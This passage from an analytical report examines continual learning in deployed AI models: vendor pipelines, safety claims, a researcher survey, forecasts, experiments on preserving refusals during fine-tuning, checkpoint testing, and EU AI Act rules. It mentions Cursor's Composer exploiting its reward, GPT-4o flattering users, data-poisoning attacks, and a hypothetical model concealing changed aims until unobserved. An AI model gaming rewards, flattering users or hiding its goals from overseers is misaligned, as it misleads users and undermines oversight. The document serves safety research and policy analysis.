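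Noeri uses this worry in its sales pitch. Choi and Guestrin compare a single centralised AI to a consultant who also advises every competitor and can change the terms at will. Noeri's customers keep ownership of their data, workflows and models, subject to the licences of any outside models. That is an advantage, but learned weights normally work only with the model they came from. The record of corrections stays useful for longer, because a firm can use it to train the next model. Datawizz promises to carry this data over to new base models.

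There is little public evidence of how large these benefits are. RELAI says it raised a financial agent's validation score from 39% to 80% and a healthcare trial's from 62% to 96%, but its announcement gives no sample sizes. Both scores started low, which left room for easy fixes. Cursor, which started with a good product and compared versions on real users, reported gains of a few per cent.

### What stands behind the safety claims

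According to UA.News, Michael Elabd, Trajectory's third co-founder, claims that the company's approach is safer than AI that improves itself autonomously because humans are involved in training. Inc. Russia reports that the founders see their approach as similar to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable, but regard human control as the critical difference.

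Elabd is probably right if the comparison is with a system that sets its own goals and retrains itself without supervision. In Trajectory's scheme, lawyers, doctors and other experts decide what counts as good work. But choosing the goal does not replace checking the results. Cursor's engineers chose Composer's reward, and Composer still found ways to exploit it.

Baseten's account of the pipeline gives a better idea of what happens to each update:

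1. A training run finishes and delivers a LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights.
2. Software merges the adapter into the base model and checks that the merge worked.
3. Further automated checks confirm that the model runs correctly with the methods that make it fast.
4. A router sends some live requests to the new version and others to the old one.
5. The new version takes over if the comparison favours it.

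The whole process takes roughly an hour. The checks have a commercial purpose, since a broken model would spoil the data for the next round of training. They test whether the model works and whether the results look better. Baseten mentions no test of refusals or harmful behaviour, and no person who signs off the release. Karanam does describe customers evaluating a new model and comparing it with their old one before they deploy it, so some customers may add such tests and a human sign-off themselves.

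A person probably could not keep up at that pace. Karanam says that training, comparing and deploying a model takes about 15 minutes of human work. At that rate, one model with 24 checkpoints a day would need six hours of work, and 100 such models would need 75 people working eight-hour days. Baseten expects a single product to serve hundreds of models. At that scale, approval would probably mean that somebody had once approved the rule for promoting new versions.

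Baseten records which model version answered each request and which training run produced that version. If the company also keeps the old versions, investigators can find the model that caused the harm after an accident.

Noeri's promise is stronger because it applies to every change. A reviewer can fairly judge a new instruction, but for a weight update has only the test results and an explanation from the system that proposed it. Even readable changes can be misleading, as in the experiment where a sensible rule for combining answers made an agent more willing to write malware. The company's website emphasises self-improvement rather than review. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* invites customers to "Let it self-improve" and describes AI that builds its own tools and trains its own models. A person could still approve each step, but a busy customer who bought the product to save work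 may not check carefully. The most useful figure Noeri could publish is how often reviewers reject a proposal.

While searching for a fix, RELAI's software tests changes by replaying earlier situations, and it keeps only the changes that don't damage what already worked. This defends against forgetting, but it protects refusals only if the replays include requests that the agent should refuse. Using the same tests throughout a search also makes them less reliable. If the software tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will almost certainly pass. A second set of tests, not used in the search, would catch most of the changes that passed by luck.

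Datawizz names more of the dangers than the others, including drift, noisy feedback and overfitting to recent traffic. To limit these dangers, it offers staged releases and monitoring, and it tests each update on the kinds of requests customers are currently sending. These tests are better at checking common tasks than at finding rare dangers. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, so a customer who cares about such requests has to add them to the tests deliberately.

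Customers pay for reliability and soon complain when they don't get it, so vendors probably do run the checks for broken software that they promise. Customers have less reason to pay for tests of harm to other people. If a firm's AI sales agent became more manipulative, the firm might not notice, or might even like the change.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills (files of instructions that a model reads when it needs them) and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be good enough. He argued that models already improve every few months, and that a company that trained its lessons into the weights would have to repeat the training for each new model or stay one model behind.

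How much this matters depends on how long models last. If it takes four weeks to teach a new model a firm's work, and a better base model arrives every five weeks, the firm has a fully taught model for one week in five. If models last a year, it has one for about 48 weeks out of 52. Anything that slows releases, including the delays laboratories have adopted for safety, therefore makes learning between releases more valuable.

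Samuel Hammond, writing the same month, argued that a long context window already does much of what a weight update would do. While reading, a language model stores two lists of numbers for each word, called a key and a value. When it processes a new word, it forms a third list, a query, and gives more influence to values whose keys resemble the query. In a simplified version, the result is

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

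where q is the query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of the i-th earlier word. Now take a single layer of weights and train it for one step on some examples. If xᵢ is an example's input and eᵢ is the layer's error on it, the training changes the layer's response to q by

η Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · q)

The two expressions have the same form. If the keys match the inputs and the values match the errors times the step size η, reading the examples has exactly the same effect as training on them. Real models are more complicated, so the equivalence holds only in simple cases. The effect also lasts only while the examples remain in the context.

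Hammond expected researchers to try to turn the stored context into a small weight update at the end of a session and to check the new model against the old one. But he thought there might not be much to gain as long as companies keep releasing better base models every few months. Relying on context also avoids the privacy problem of weights that contain users' data.

This view had some practical support. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his older projects before starting a new one. It found that a dataset had caused trouble two months earlier and planned around it. That is close to what people mean by learning on the job, and it required only files and a model that read them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had argued in 2025 that more context and computing power would produce something indistinguishable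 from continual learning.

The sellers' best reply is that a firm pays for its notes every time the model reads them, and that some abilities may be hard to convey in notes at all. Datawizz's approach also weakens Mowshowitz's objection, because a firm that keeps its training data does not start from nothing with each new model, though it must still pay to repeat the training. Gradient Flow expects saved memories and revised instructions to spread first, usually with a person approving them. It expects weight updates to come later, in high-volume, valuable work where the feedback is clear.

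Mowshowitz and Hammond seem to have the stronger argument for most office work in 2026. If they are right, that is good for safety because people can read and delete text, although agents have also learned bad habits from text.

### A small survey of safety researchers

Ten AI safety researchers answered a 2026 survey on continual learning, and nine allowed publication of their answers. They included doctoral students, an undergraduate and staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies:

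- Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%.
- Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. The survey defined these as systems able to do most of the world's full-time jobs, or work that earns over half of all wages.
- Eight of nine expected continual learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals.
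- Three of seven expected early transformative agents of this kind to undergo significant goal drift because of that reflection.

The answers suggest that many of these researchers accept that agents will reflect on their goals but doubt that reflection will change those goals much. However, the two questions concerned different agents and had different numbers of replies. One respondent thought a model would reflect mainly when its habits conflicted or its goals did not cover a situation, and saw less reason for an agent with a single dominant goal to do so.

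With only seven people, the fractions are weak evidence about the field. Even in a random sample, three out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 82%. These seven were not a random sample, and one of them was Mallen, who wrote the main argument about values spreading through shared memory. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

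The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. One respondent gave a 40% chance that agents would be widespread, but would have said 65% for working prototypes that cost, reliability or security kept out of general use. Respondents agreed most clearly about attacks, and everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to train a model to misbehave.

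### Forecasts and what became of them

Better-known forecasters have disagreed just as widely.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
| July or August 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems |
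| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | About a decade to fix the faults of agents, including this one |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Skills and context will prove good enough within the year |
| 2026 | Ronak Malde, Trajectory | Immediate learning from use is still far away |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as continual learning. Patel's example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands a client's taste and audience as well as a human editor would. His test doesn't require changes to the model's weights, so a system that keeps notes could pass if the notes worked well enough. Karpathy's forecast covered several weaknesses, including poor computer use, and he did not give a separate date for continual learning.

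Kokotajlo accepted Patel's description of the goal but expected it sooner, because he thinks AI that codes better than any person will speed up the research needed to reach it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, the leading model's weights change daily by early 2027. Cursor has already updated a coding model more often than that, which suggests that update frequency alone is a poor measure of progress.

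Douglas's forecast has the nearest deadline. By early December 2026, no news coverage had reported that a leading laboratory had a general-purpose model whose weights kept changing in use. He looks likely to be wrong on the strict definition, unless a laboratory has such a model in private or releases one within weeks. He is arguably right on Mowshowitz's definition, since agents with good notes now do some of what Douglas may have meant. The word "satisfying" is too vague to settle whether his forecast is correct.

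Amodei's remark is even vaguer, and both he and Douglas work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. Malde has a similar interest, but he said the complete version was far off even while presenting his own company's technology, which makes his caution more persuasive.

### Public products or internal tools

A laboratory that built a model with unbounded, opaque updates would have good reasons to use it only internally. There, it could choose the model's tasks, and software and experiments would give clear feedback. One survey respondent thinks this is why laboratories have not already released continual learners. After release, a developer doesn't know what users will write, so it can't control what the model becomes. Contracts are another obstacle, because many restrict training on customers' data. Karanam's workaround is to generate artificial examples that resemble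 a customer's data and train on those.

Competition pushes laboratories to release these models. If people come to prefer an assistant that has learned their work, a laboratory that waits six months may lose customers who then have a reason not to come back. Another respondent suggested that gains in capability might come to require wide deployment, because models would get the experience they learn from by being used. A third expected continual learning to speed up public adoption so much that a pause in AI development would become politically harder.

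But a laboratory can get most of this advantage without releasing an unbounded learner. It can keep customers from leaving by saving notes for each user, and it can train its next model on conversations with a frozen one. Mowshowitz's argument also applies here, since a lead that exists only in the learned weights mostly disappears when a better base model arrives. A rival that waited has therefore not fallen permanently behind.

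Over the next few years, the large laboratories will therefore probably sell saved notes and frequent, tested checkpoints, and keep less restricted kinds of learning for their own research. Smaller firms are harder to predict. Trajectory has opened its training platform to the public, and anyone with an open model can train it on data from users without the checks that Baseten or Datawizz provides. Such a model would usually be less capable than the best private ones and often do one narrow job, which limits the harm.

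Keeping a model that keeps learning inside the company also removes some protection. Half a billion people could notice that GPT-4o had started flattering users, but only the company's staff and their monitoring software could catch a research agent whose behavior drifted. A weak form of this internal learning may already exist. One respondent pointed out that agents inside AI companies might already share much of what they learn through common code and skill files.

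## Tests of methods for keeping a learning model safe

A company can try to keep a learning model safe by adding safeguards during training, controlling where the model stores what it learns, or testing each new version before release. Most published tests cover safeguards during training. They use fairly small models and measure whether those models still refuse harmful requests, which is easier to check than whether their aims have changed.

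### Replaying old lessons and protecting important weights

Replay, which mixes old examples in with the new, suits safety training because the developer already has the old examples, namely harmful requests and the refusals that should follow. A version called dark experience replay (DER) also stores the scores that the tested model gave to each possible next word. It then penalises later versions for departing from them:

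loss = loss on new data + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored request, z is the tested model's list of scores, f(x) is the current model's list, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The double bars mean squaring each difference and adding the results. Suppose the tested model scored "I", the start of a refusal, at 5 and "Sure" at 1, and an update changes these to 4 and 3. The model still prefers to refuse, but the penalty is already (5 − 4)² + (1 − 3)² = 5. DER therefore starts to correct the model before its refusals fail.

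Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights instead:

loss = loss on new data + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,tested)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the refusals depend on weight i. It resembles the curvature term in the earlier formula for lost refusals, but EWC estimates it separately for each weight, so the method can miss damage from many weights changing together.

Alssum and colleagues compared these methods with several others. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths, film reviews or Python code. For the replay methods, they kept a set of safety examples 5% the size of the new data. In some runs, they also made a tenth of the new data harmful.

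The comparison includes two other methods. A-GEM checks each update against stored safety examples and removes any part that would make refusals less likely. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the tested model's, without storing old examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after training on maths or code.

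| Method | Maths | Code | Maths, 10% harmful data | Code, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

DER was the most reliable method. Even when 30% of the maths data was harmful, its rate rose only to 4.8%. LwF's rate reached 55.6% once the harmful share was 20%. Oddly, its results are identical in the clean and 10% columns, which might be a copying error. EWC did badly on maths. On code it protected refusals, but the model learned less of the new skill, solving 8.5% of the test problems instead of 20.7%.

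DER also worked on other models. After maths training, it cut the rate from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B.

DER's main drawback was unnecessary refusals. After training on partly harmful data, the LLaMA2 models it protected refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that trains on its users' approval would find this hard to sustain, because users would rate the refusals poorly. DER also lowered the maths score on clean data from 24.8% to 22.0%. It needed few stored examples, though. Cutting them from 250 to 50 raised the unsafe rate on partly harmful maths data from 2.3% to 3.5%.

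These experiments involved a single round of fine-tuning, but a deployed model might go through hundreds. With DER, the stored scores can always come from the tested version, which is useful over many updates. If engineers replaced them with the latest checkpoint's scores after every update, the standard would drift along with the model. The stored requests also have to cover the right dangers, since a model could keep refusing all of them and still learn to help with a harmful request that wasn't included.

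### Choosing which examples to learn from

A company can also protect refusals by leaving out the training examples that damage them most. Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients do the most harm, so they built a filter. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, which leaves about 68%. It then measures the gradient size of each remaining example and keeps the ones closest to the median for training, which amount to a fifth of the original batch.

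They tested the filter on the four harmless subjects described earlier, taught one after another. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers. The KL penalty is the penalty on output probabilities described earlier. O-LoRA adds a small set of weights for each subject and keeps each set perpendicular to the earlier ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Relative training time |
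|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% | 1.00 |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% | Not reported |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 1.42 |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | Not reported |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% | 1.03 |
| Middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 1.50 |

Training Llama on a random fifth of the examples produced nearly half of the improvement, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on fewer examples. But the filter did better than random selection on all three models, and average scores on the subjects themselves stayed about the same or rose.

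The widely used KL penalty barely helped here, and training with it took 42% longer than ordinary training. A stronger penalty might have protected refusals better, but it would also have limited how much the model could learn.

Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama less safe, but their main results show a small improvement in safety. EWC did raise Llama's unsafe rate on HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, from 27.8% to 31.0%. The gradient filter cut the rate to 5.0%.

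The order of the subjects had a large effect too. When the team taught Llama the same four subjects in two other orders, the average unsafe rate with the filter was about 1%, compared with 18.3% in the original order. A company can't choose the order in which customers bring their work to a deployed model.

The filter mostly removes examples with short answers. Answers in the examples with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with about 55 in the middle group. In a deployed product, the short answers might include the corrections that users most want the model to remember. The filter also screens examples by gradient size rather than content, so an attacker could try to write harmful examples with average-sized gradients. Bach and colleagues trained only on harmless data, so their experiments don't show how well the filter would work against such an attack.

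### Proving that an update stays within bounds

These methods all reduce the chance of damage but guarantee nothing. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Every model whose weights stay within these limits keeps at least a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If the limits for one weight are 0.490 and 0.520 and an update would move it to 0.530, the software sets it to 0.520. The limits stay fixed however many updates follow, so small changes cannot add up to a large one.

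The method calculates the range of possible outputs, because no computer could test every combination of weights within the limits. Suppose a tiny model calculates 2w₁ + w₂ for some example, and its answer is right if the total is positive. If w₁ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and w₂ anywhere from −0.3 to −0.1, the total must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Every model within those limits therefore gets this example right. Repeating the calculation for many examples gives a minimum accuracy for the whole set of models.

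To extend the guarantee beyond those examples, the method subtracts a margin for sampling error. For accuracy, this margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and a β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a minimum of 90% on the sample supports a guarantee of about 86%. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

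The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, so it would even cover an attacker's data. But it assumes that the examples are a random, held-out sample of the earlier task and that the measure of success has a fixed minimum and maximum. The basic method also works only if the network's activation functions, which transform the signals between layers, never decrease as their input rises. Many language models use functions that dip slightly, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say this requirement can be relaxed.

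The method was tested on small image classifiers and on text classifiers for hate speech and sentiment. The text classifiers used the internal representations of existing language models, which stayed frozen while only a single layer on top changed. The results included useful guarantees for the original task, often with little loss on the new one. None of the tests involved updating a whole language model that writes text.

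Checking one set of limits takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The larger problem is that the limits may leave the model unable to learn. In one test on handwritten digits, a network confined to the basic limits averaged only 20% accuracy on its second task. This rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of that task to decide which weights needed more freedom to change. A company could estimate its customers' future work from their past work, but part of the reason for letting a model learn after deployment is to handle work that the company didn't expect.

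The range of possible outputs tends to widen with each layer, so in a large, deep network the limits on the early layers may have to be so tight that those layers hardly change. A guarantee about average accuracy can also hide a serious failure. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would meet a 99% minimum even if every harmful request it answered concerned biological weapons.

### Repeating the character training

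A company could also let an update do some damage and repair it before release. One proposal would add the short daily session of character training mentioned earlier to a cycle like the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor. Cursor hasn't disclosed any character training in its cycle, and nobody appears to have published a test of the combination.

Whether repeated sessions would be enough depends on how much of the damage each one repairs. Suppose each day's work moves a model's character one unit away from the tested version. If a daily session removes a fifth of the accumulated distance, the distance after each session levels off at four units. If the session instead removes half a unit regardless of the distance, the distance grows by half a unit a day and exceeds 180 units after a year.

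The earlier experiments had mixed results. Ten safety examples restored refusals in Llama, but safety data making up as much as 75% of the training mix hardly reduced manipulation in simulated therapy. A 30-minute safety training session in a five-hour cycle would take a tenth of the available time, which is acceptable if it works. The harder problem is that the session can only include situations the developer has thought of, and the model might learn to behave well in those while learning different behavior during its work.

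### Memory that people can read and erase

How easily people can inspect and correct text memory depends on its design. The post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends keeping the memory in ordinary language, letting people see how the model retrieves it and detach it from the model, and requiring the model to reason about a memory in words before using it. Its preferred design resembles Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has to issue an explicit command to save a note in a file that anyone can edit.

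Some training that normally changes a model's weights can produce text instead. The post describes one such method, prompt optimisation, by Biddulph and Carroll. A model attempts many tasks, and a second model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the first model's standing instructions to earn more reward. If the reward favours flattery, the new instructions might tell the model to praise the user's plans, and a reviewer could delete that line before anyone used it.

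Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that teaching a model through text instructions performs worse than reinforcement learning on its weights, and that one set of instructions may not have room for every useful strategy. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests using text for the most safety-critical lessons and weights for the rest. That would require identifying those lessons in advance, which is difficult because even ordinary notes about fixing bugs can coincide with a large fall in refusals.

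Software could record which notes were in the context window whenever the agent wrote a new one. If staff found a bad note about refunds, they could list every later note it might have influenced. These records would take little storage, but they would produce false leads, because an agent can read a note without using it. If the bad note was present in 1,000 sessions, staff would have to delete many harmless notes or examine them one by one.

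This kind of review needs its own tests. An experimenter could plant harmful notes among thousands of ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers found before an agent acted on them. That count would be more useful than knowing that people could in principle have read every note.

### Testing every checkpoint

A company can test each checkpoint and reject the bad ones, however it trains its model. The test has to be large enough to detect small changes and cost little enough to repeat after every update.

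Suppose the tested model gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of dangerous prompts, and the company wants to notice if this rises to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of prompts each version must answer is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.015. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The answer is about 7,700 prompts per checkpoint. With the 520 prompts in one of Bach and colleagues' tests, the company would expect about five harmful answers before the rise and eight after it, a difference that could easily be luck.

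At 1,750 checkpoints a year, the company would run about 13.5 million prompts, which is feasible if another model judges the answers. Detecting the same rise separately in each of 11 categories of harm would take about 85,000 prompts per checkpoint. Even if the model never changed, around 44 checkpoints a year would look significantly worse by chance. Retesting those on fresh prompts would remove most of these false alarms.

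The choice of which version to compare each checkpoint with matters even more. If the company accepts any checkpoint whose rate of harmful answers is no more than 0.5 percentage points above the last one's, the rate can rise from 1% to 11% over 20 checkpoints. The company must therefore compare each checkpoint with the original tested version. About 85 prompts per version would usually reveal a rise that large.

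Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before also becomes less reliable as the model gets worse. Chance variation is greater at higher rates, so the company would need about 31,000 prompts per version to detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%. A test that was large enough at the start would then miss most increases of the same size.

After the automated tests, the company can release the new version to a small share of users. If that version handles 10,000 conversations and causes some harm in one of every 1,000, there should be about ten cases, but the company will find them only if somebody looks. OpenAI first tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group, and the trial counted in the model's favour because the users liked it.

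If a fault gets through, the company can restore an earlier version, provided it has saved one. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a year of checkpoints at Cursor's fastest pace would need 3.5 petabytes. Saving only small sets of LoRA weights would take far less. Restoring the weights does not undo what the model did in the meantime. It may have written notes for later sessions, produced training data or changed a customer's software, and the restored model could learn the same fault again from what the faulty version left behind.

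### Testing how behaviour changes over time

Comparing checkpoints shows how far a system has changed, but a developer also needs to know how it responds to months of experience. Existing research offers few standards for testing this. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) surveys 262 papers on validating AI agents. The largest group, 105 papers, covers behaviour, but most of these measure whether the agent completed its task. Even tests of harmful actions usually lack criteria for judging whether an agent's behaviour remains acceptable as the system changes.

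Pacchiardi and colleagues make the most developed proposal, which is for developers to test whole histories of learning. In addition to the simulated histories and forecasting program described earlier, *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends test environments where evaluators can feed the system hostile inputs, simulated users react realistically to what it does, and some runs let the system choose more of its own activities.

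A "circuit breaker" could then pause or reverse the updates if the system stopped behaving as forecast. For example, if the program forecast a refusal rate between 97% and 99% for the next week and the measured rate was 94%, learning would stop until engineers found out why. This could catch a change before it became dangerous, but only if the program was forecasting the behaviour that changed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend research on "contractive" update rules, which bring similar systems closer together as they learn. Suppose two copies of a model start one unit apart because of a small difference in experience. If each update multiplies the gap by 0.9, it shrinks to 0.12 after 20 updates, whereas multiplying by 1.1 each time widens it to 6.7. Forecasting is much easier in the first case. But predictable learning is not necessarily safe, since every copy could converge on the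 same bad habit.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests specific things to look for in these histories. Testers could check whether a chatbot becomes steadily more certain about an unresolved question, or uses a weakness it inferred in one conversation to influence a user in another. They could also have the user express a new goal and see whether the system changes course. These tests should use the real product's memory settings and instructions, because both can change what even a frozen model does across sessions.

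### What protection against changed aims would require

Refusals are convenient to experiment on because a developer can write down a harmful request and the desired answer. DER can store that pair, EWC can estimate which weights the refusal depends on, and a tester can count the failures. Developers have no equivalent list of requests and answers for a model's aims. For example, a model that had come to value influence over people might answer every question about influence correctly, and act against those answers only during a long project where it had an opportunity to gain influence and expected nobody to notice.

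Each safeguard would therefore need something that nobody has yet supplied. Replay would need examples of decisions that a model makes differently when its aims have changed. Certified updates would need a fixed-scale measure of a model's aims and a way to draw random samples of the situations that matter. Larger test sets would not help against a model that recognised the tests. Model size may also matter. The largest model in the experiments on replay and gradient selection had 8 billion weights, and a more capable model might reflect on its goals in ways that these models don't.

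Researchers could begin by producing such changes on purpose. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes training a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then putting it in a situation that involves all of them and observing how it resolves the conflict. The paper also proposes giving a model a list of principles to revise, then passing the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeating this until a copy makes no more changes. Principles that survived this process might be better candidates for character training. But a model might follow different principles at work from those it chose in a test, so researchers would also have to compare its revisions with its behavior.

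Another proposal in the post limits what a changed model can do without first identifying its aims. The learning model writes each response, and software measures how far its choice of words departs from what the frozen, tested version would have written. At each word, the departure is

Σ p_new(v) ln(p_new(v) / p_tested(v))

where the sum runs over every possible next word v. If the learning model is certain of a word to which the tested version gave a 1% chance, the departure is ln 100, or about 4.6. Once the total passes a set limit, the tested version writes the rest. A limit of 23 would allow five departures of that size, and training under this rule might teach the model to save them for places where its new knowledge matters most.

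This would make it hard for the learning model to write a long and unusual plan, but some harmful decisions take only one word. If the tested version would approve a payment half the time, a changed model could approve it every time with a penalty of only ln 2, or about 0.7.

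## How laws treat a product that changes after approval

A company that can measure how far its model has drifted may have no legal duty to do so. Product laws usually create such a duty when a product changes enough, by requiring someone to test it again or publish new information about it. This suits a product that an engineer alters on a known date, but a model that learns from its users can change every night without any one change being large enough to trigger the duty. Whether the duty applies then depends largely on whether regulators judge each night's change separately or add them up.

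### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before one goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that built it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on, for example, accuracy, data and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

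The definition of a substantial change in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers only changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, explains that such a change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, though the author alone is responsible for the analysis.

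CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds attendance records so that the tool can also judge existing staff for promotion, and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. It then becomes the provider and has to arrange the new assessment. Routine retraining on the past year's applications is a harder case, because the data are the same kind but the tool may start to treat some groups differently.

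Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the outset.

Nobody can list in advance what a model will learn from future interactions, but a provider can set limits on the result. For the hiring tool, it might declare that the importance of past experience will vary, that the selection rates for men and women will stay within three percentage points of each other, and that the tool will never analyse video. Learning within those limits would need no new assessment. In effect, the exception allows updates that stay within a set distance of the assessed version. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their certified limits on weights could serve as evidence for regulators.

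The provider has a reason to make the limits wide. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because a broad assessment means more work at the start but fewer reassessments later. Outside assessors have only a small role in checking those limits. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, biometric systems are the only category on the Act's list of high-risk uses for which outside assessors currently need a designation. The maker of a hiring tool therefore assesses its own product, and a vague plan might go unchallenged until an authority investigates.

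Small unplanned changes are a separate problem because they can add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, could require a periodic check for this. The check is not yet a rule, and CERRE presents it as a possible backstop to weigh against the cost to companies. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

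A planned update to one system can also make another, unchanged system less safe. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and passes the score to two others, one that advises on anaesthetics and one that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems were tested on the old scores, so the ward system may now miss patients it would previously have flagged. The hospital's care has become riskier, even though no single product has undergone a substantial modification.

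### Feedback loops and the new dates

The Act also requires providers to control feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning. In these loops, biased outputs affect the data the system later learns from. A hiring tool can easily create one because employers learn how well people perform only if they hire them, so a tool that wrongly rejects good candidates from some group will rarely receive evidence of its mistake.

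Suppose two equally qualified groups start with equal shares of the shortlist, and each monthly retraining multiplies the odds in favour of one group by 1.1. After one month that group has 52% of the places, which could be mistaken for chance. After a year it has 76%.

Detecting this bias may require data on ethnicity or health, which privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendments allow more companies to process such data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and they specifically mention cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the wider provisions on robustness, so the duty may be hard to apply.

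The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and education. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the requirements start on 2 August 2028.

Older systems may stay exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation's explanation of this grace period does not address learning. A provider could argue that the design is the learning procedure, which stays the same while the weights change every night. A regulator could reply that the system now behaves differently from the one that qualified for the grace period. The provider would also have no initial conformity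 assessment, and so no list of planned changes to compare the actual changes with.

### When a modified general-purpose model gets a new provider

General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate rules. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release, so a nightly update doesn't create a new model in law. Even without a specific trigger, the provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle.

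The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules goes further. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has changed its capabilities. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. A fixed schedule suits models that change gradually, because nobody has to decide which nightly update changed the model enough to require a new report.

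A different company that modifies the model may become the provider of a new model. According to CERRE, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a practical indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Few companies that fine-tune a model would reach that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights that took 10²⁵ operations to train was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. A customer that trained it on another billion tokens a day would need about 15 years to reach a third of that, even if regulators counted the cumulative total. Reinforcement learning would reach the threshold sooner, because generating the model's attempts also takes computing power. But computing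 power would still be a poor measure of safety, since training on 100 harmless examples was enough to badly weaken Llama's refusals.

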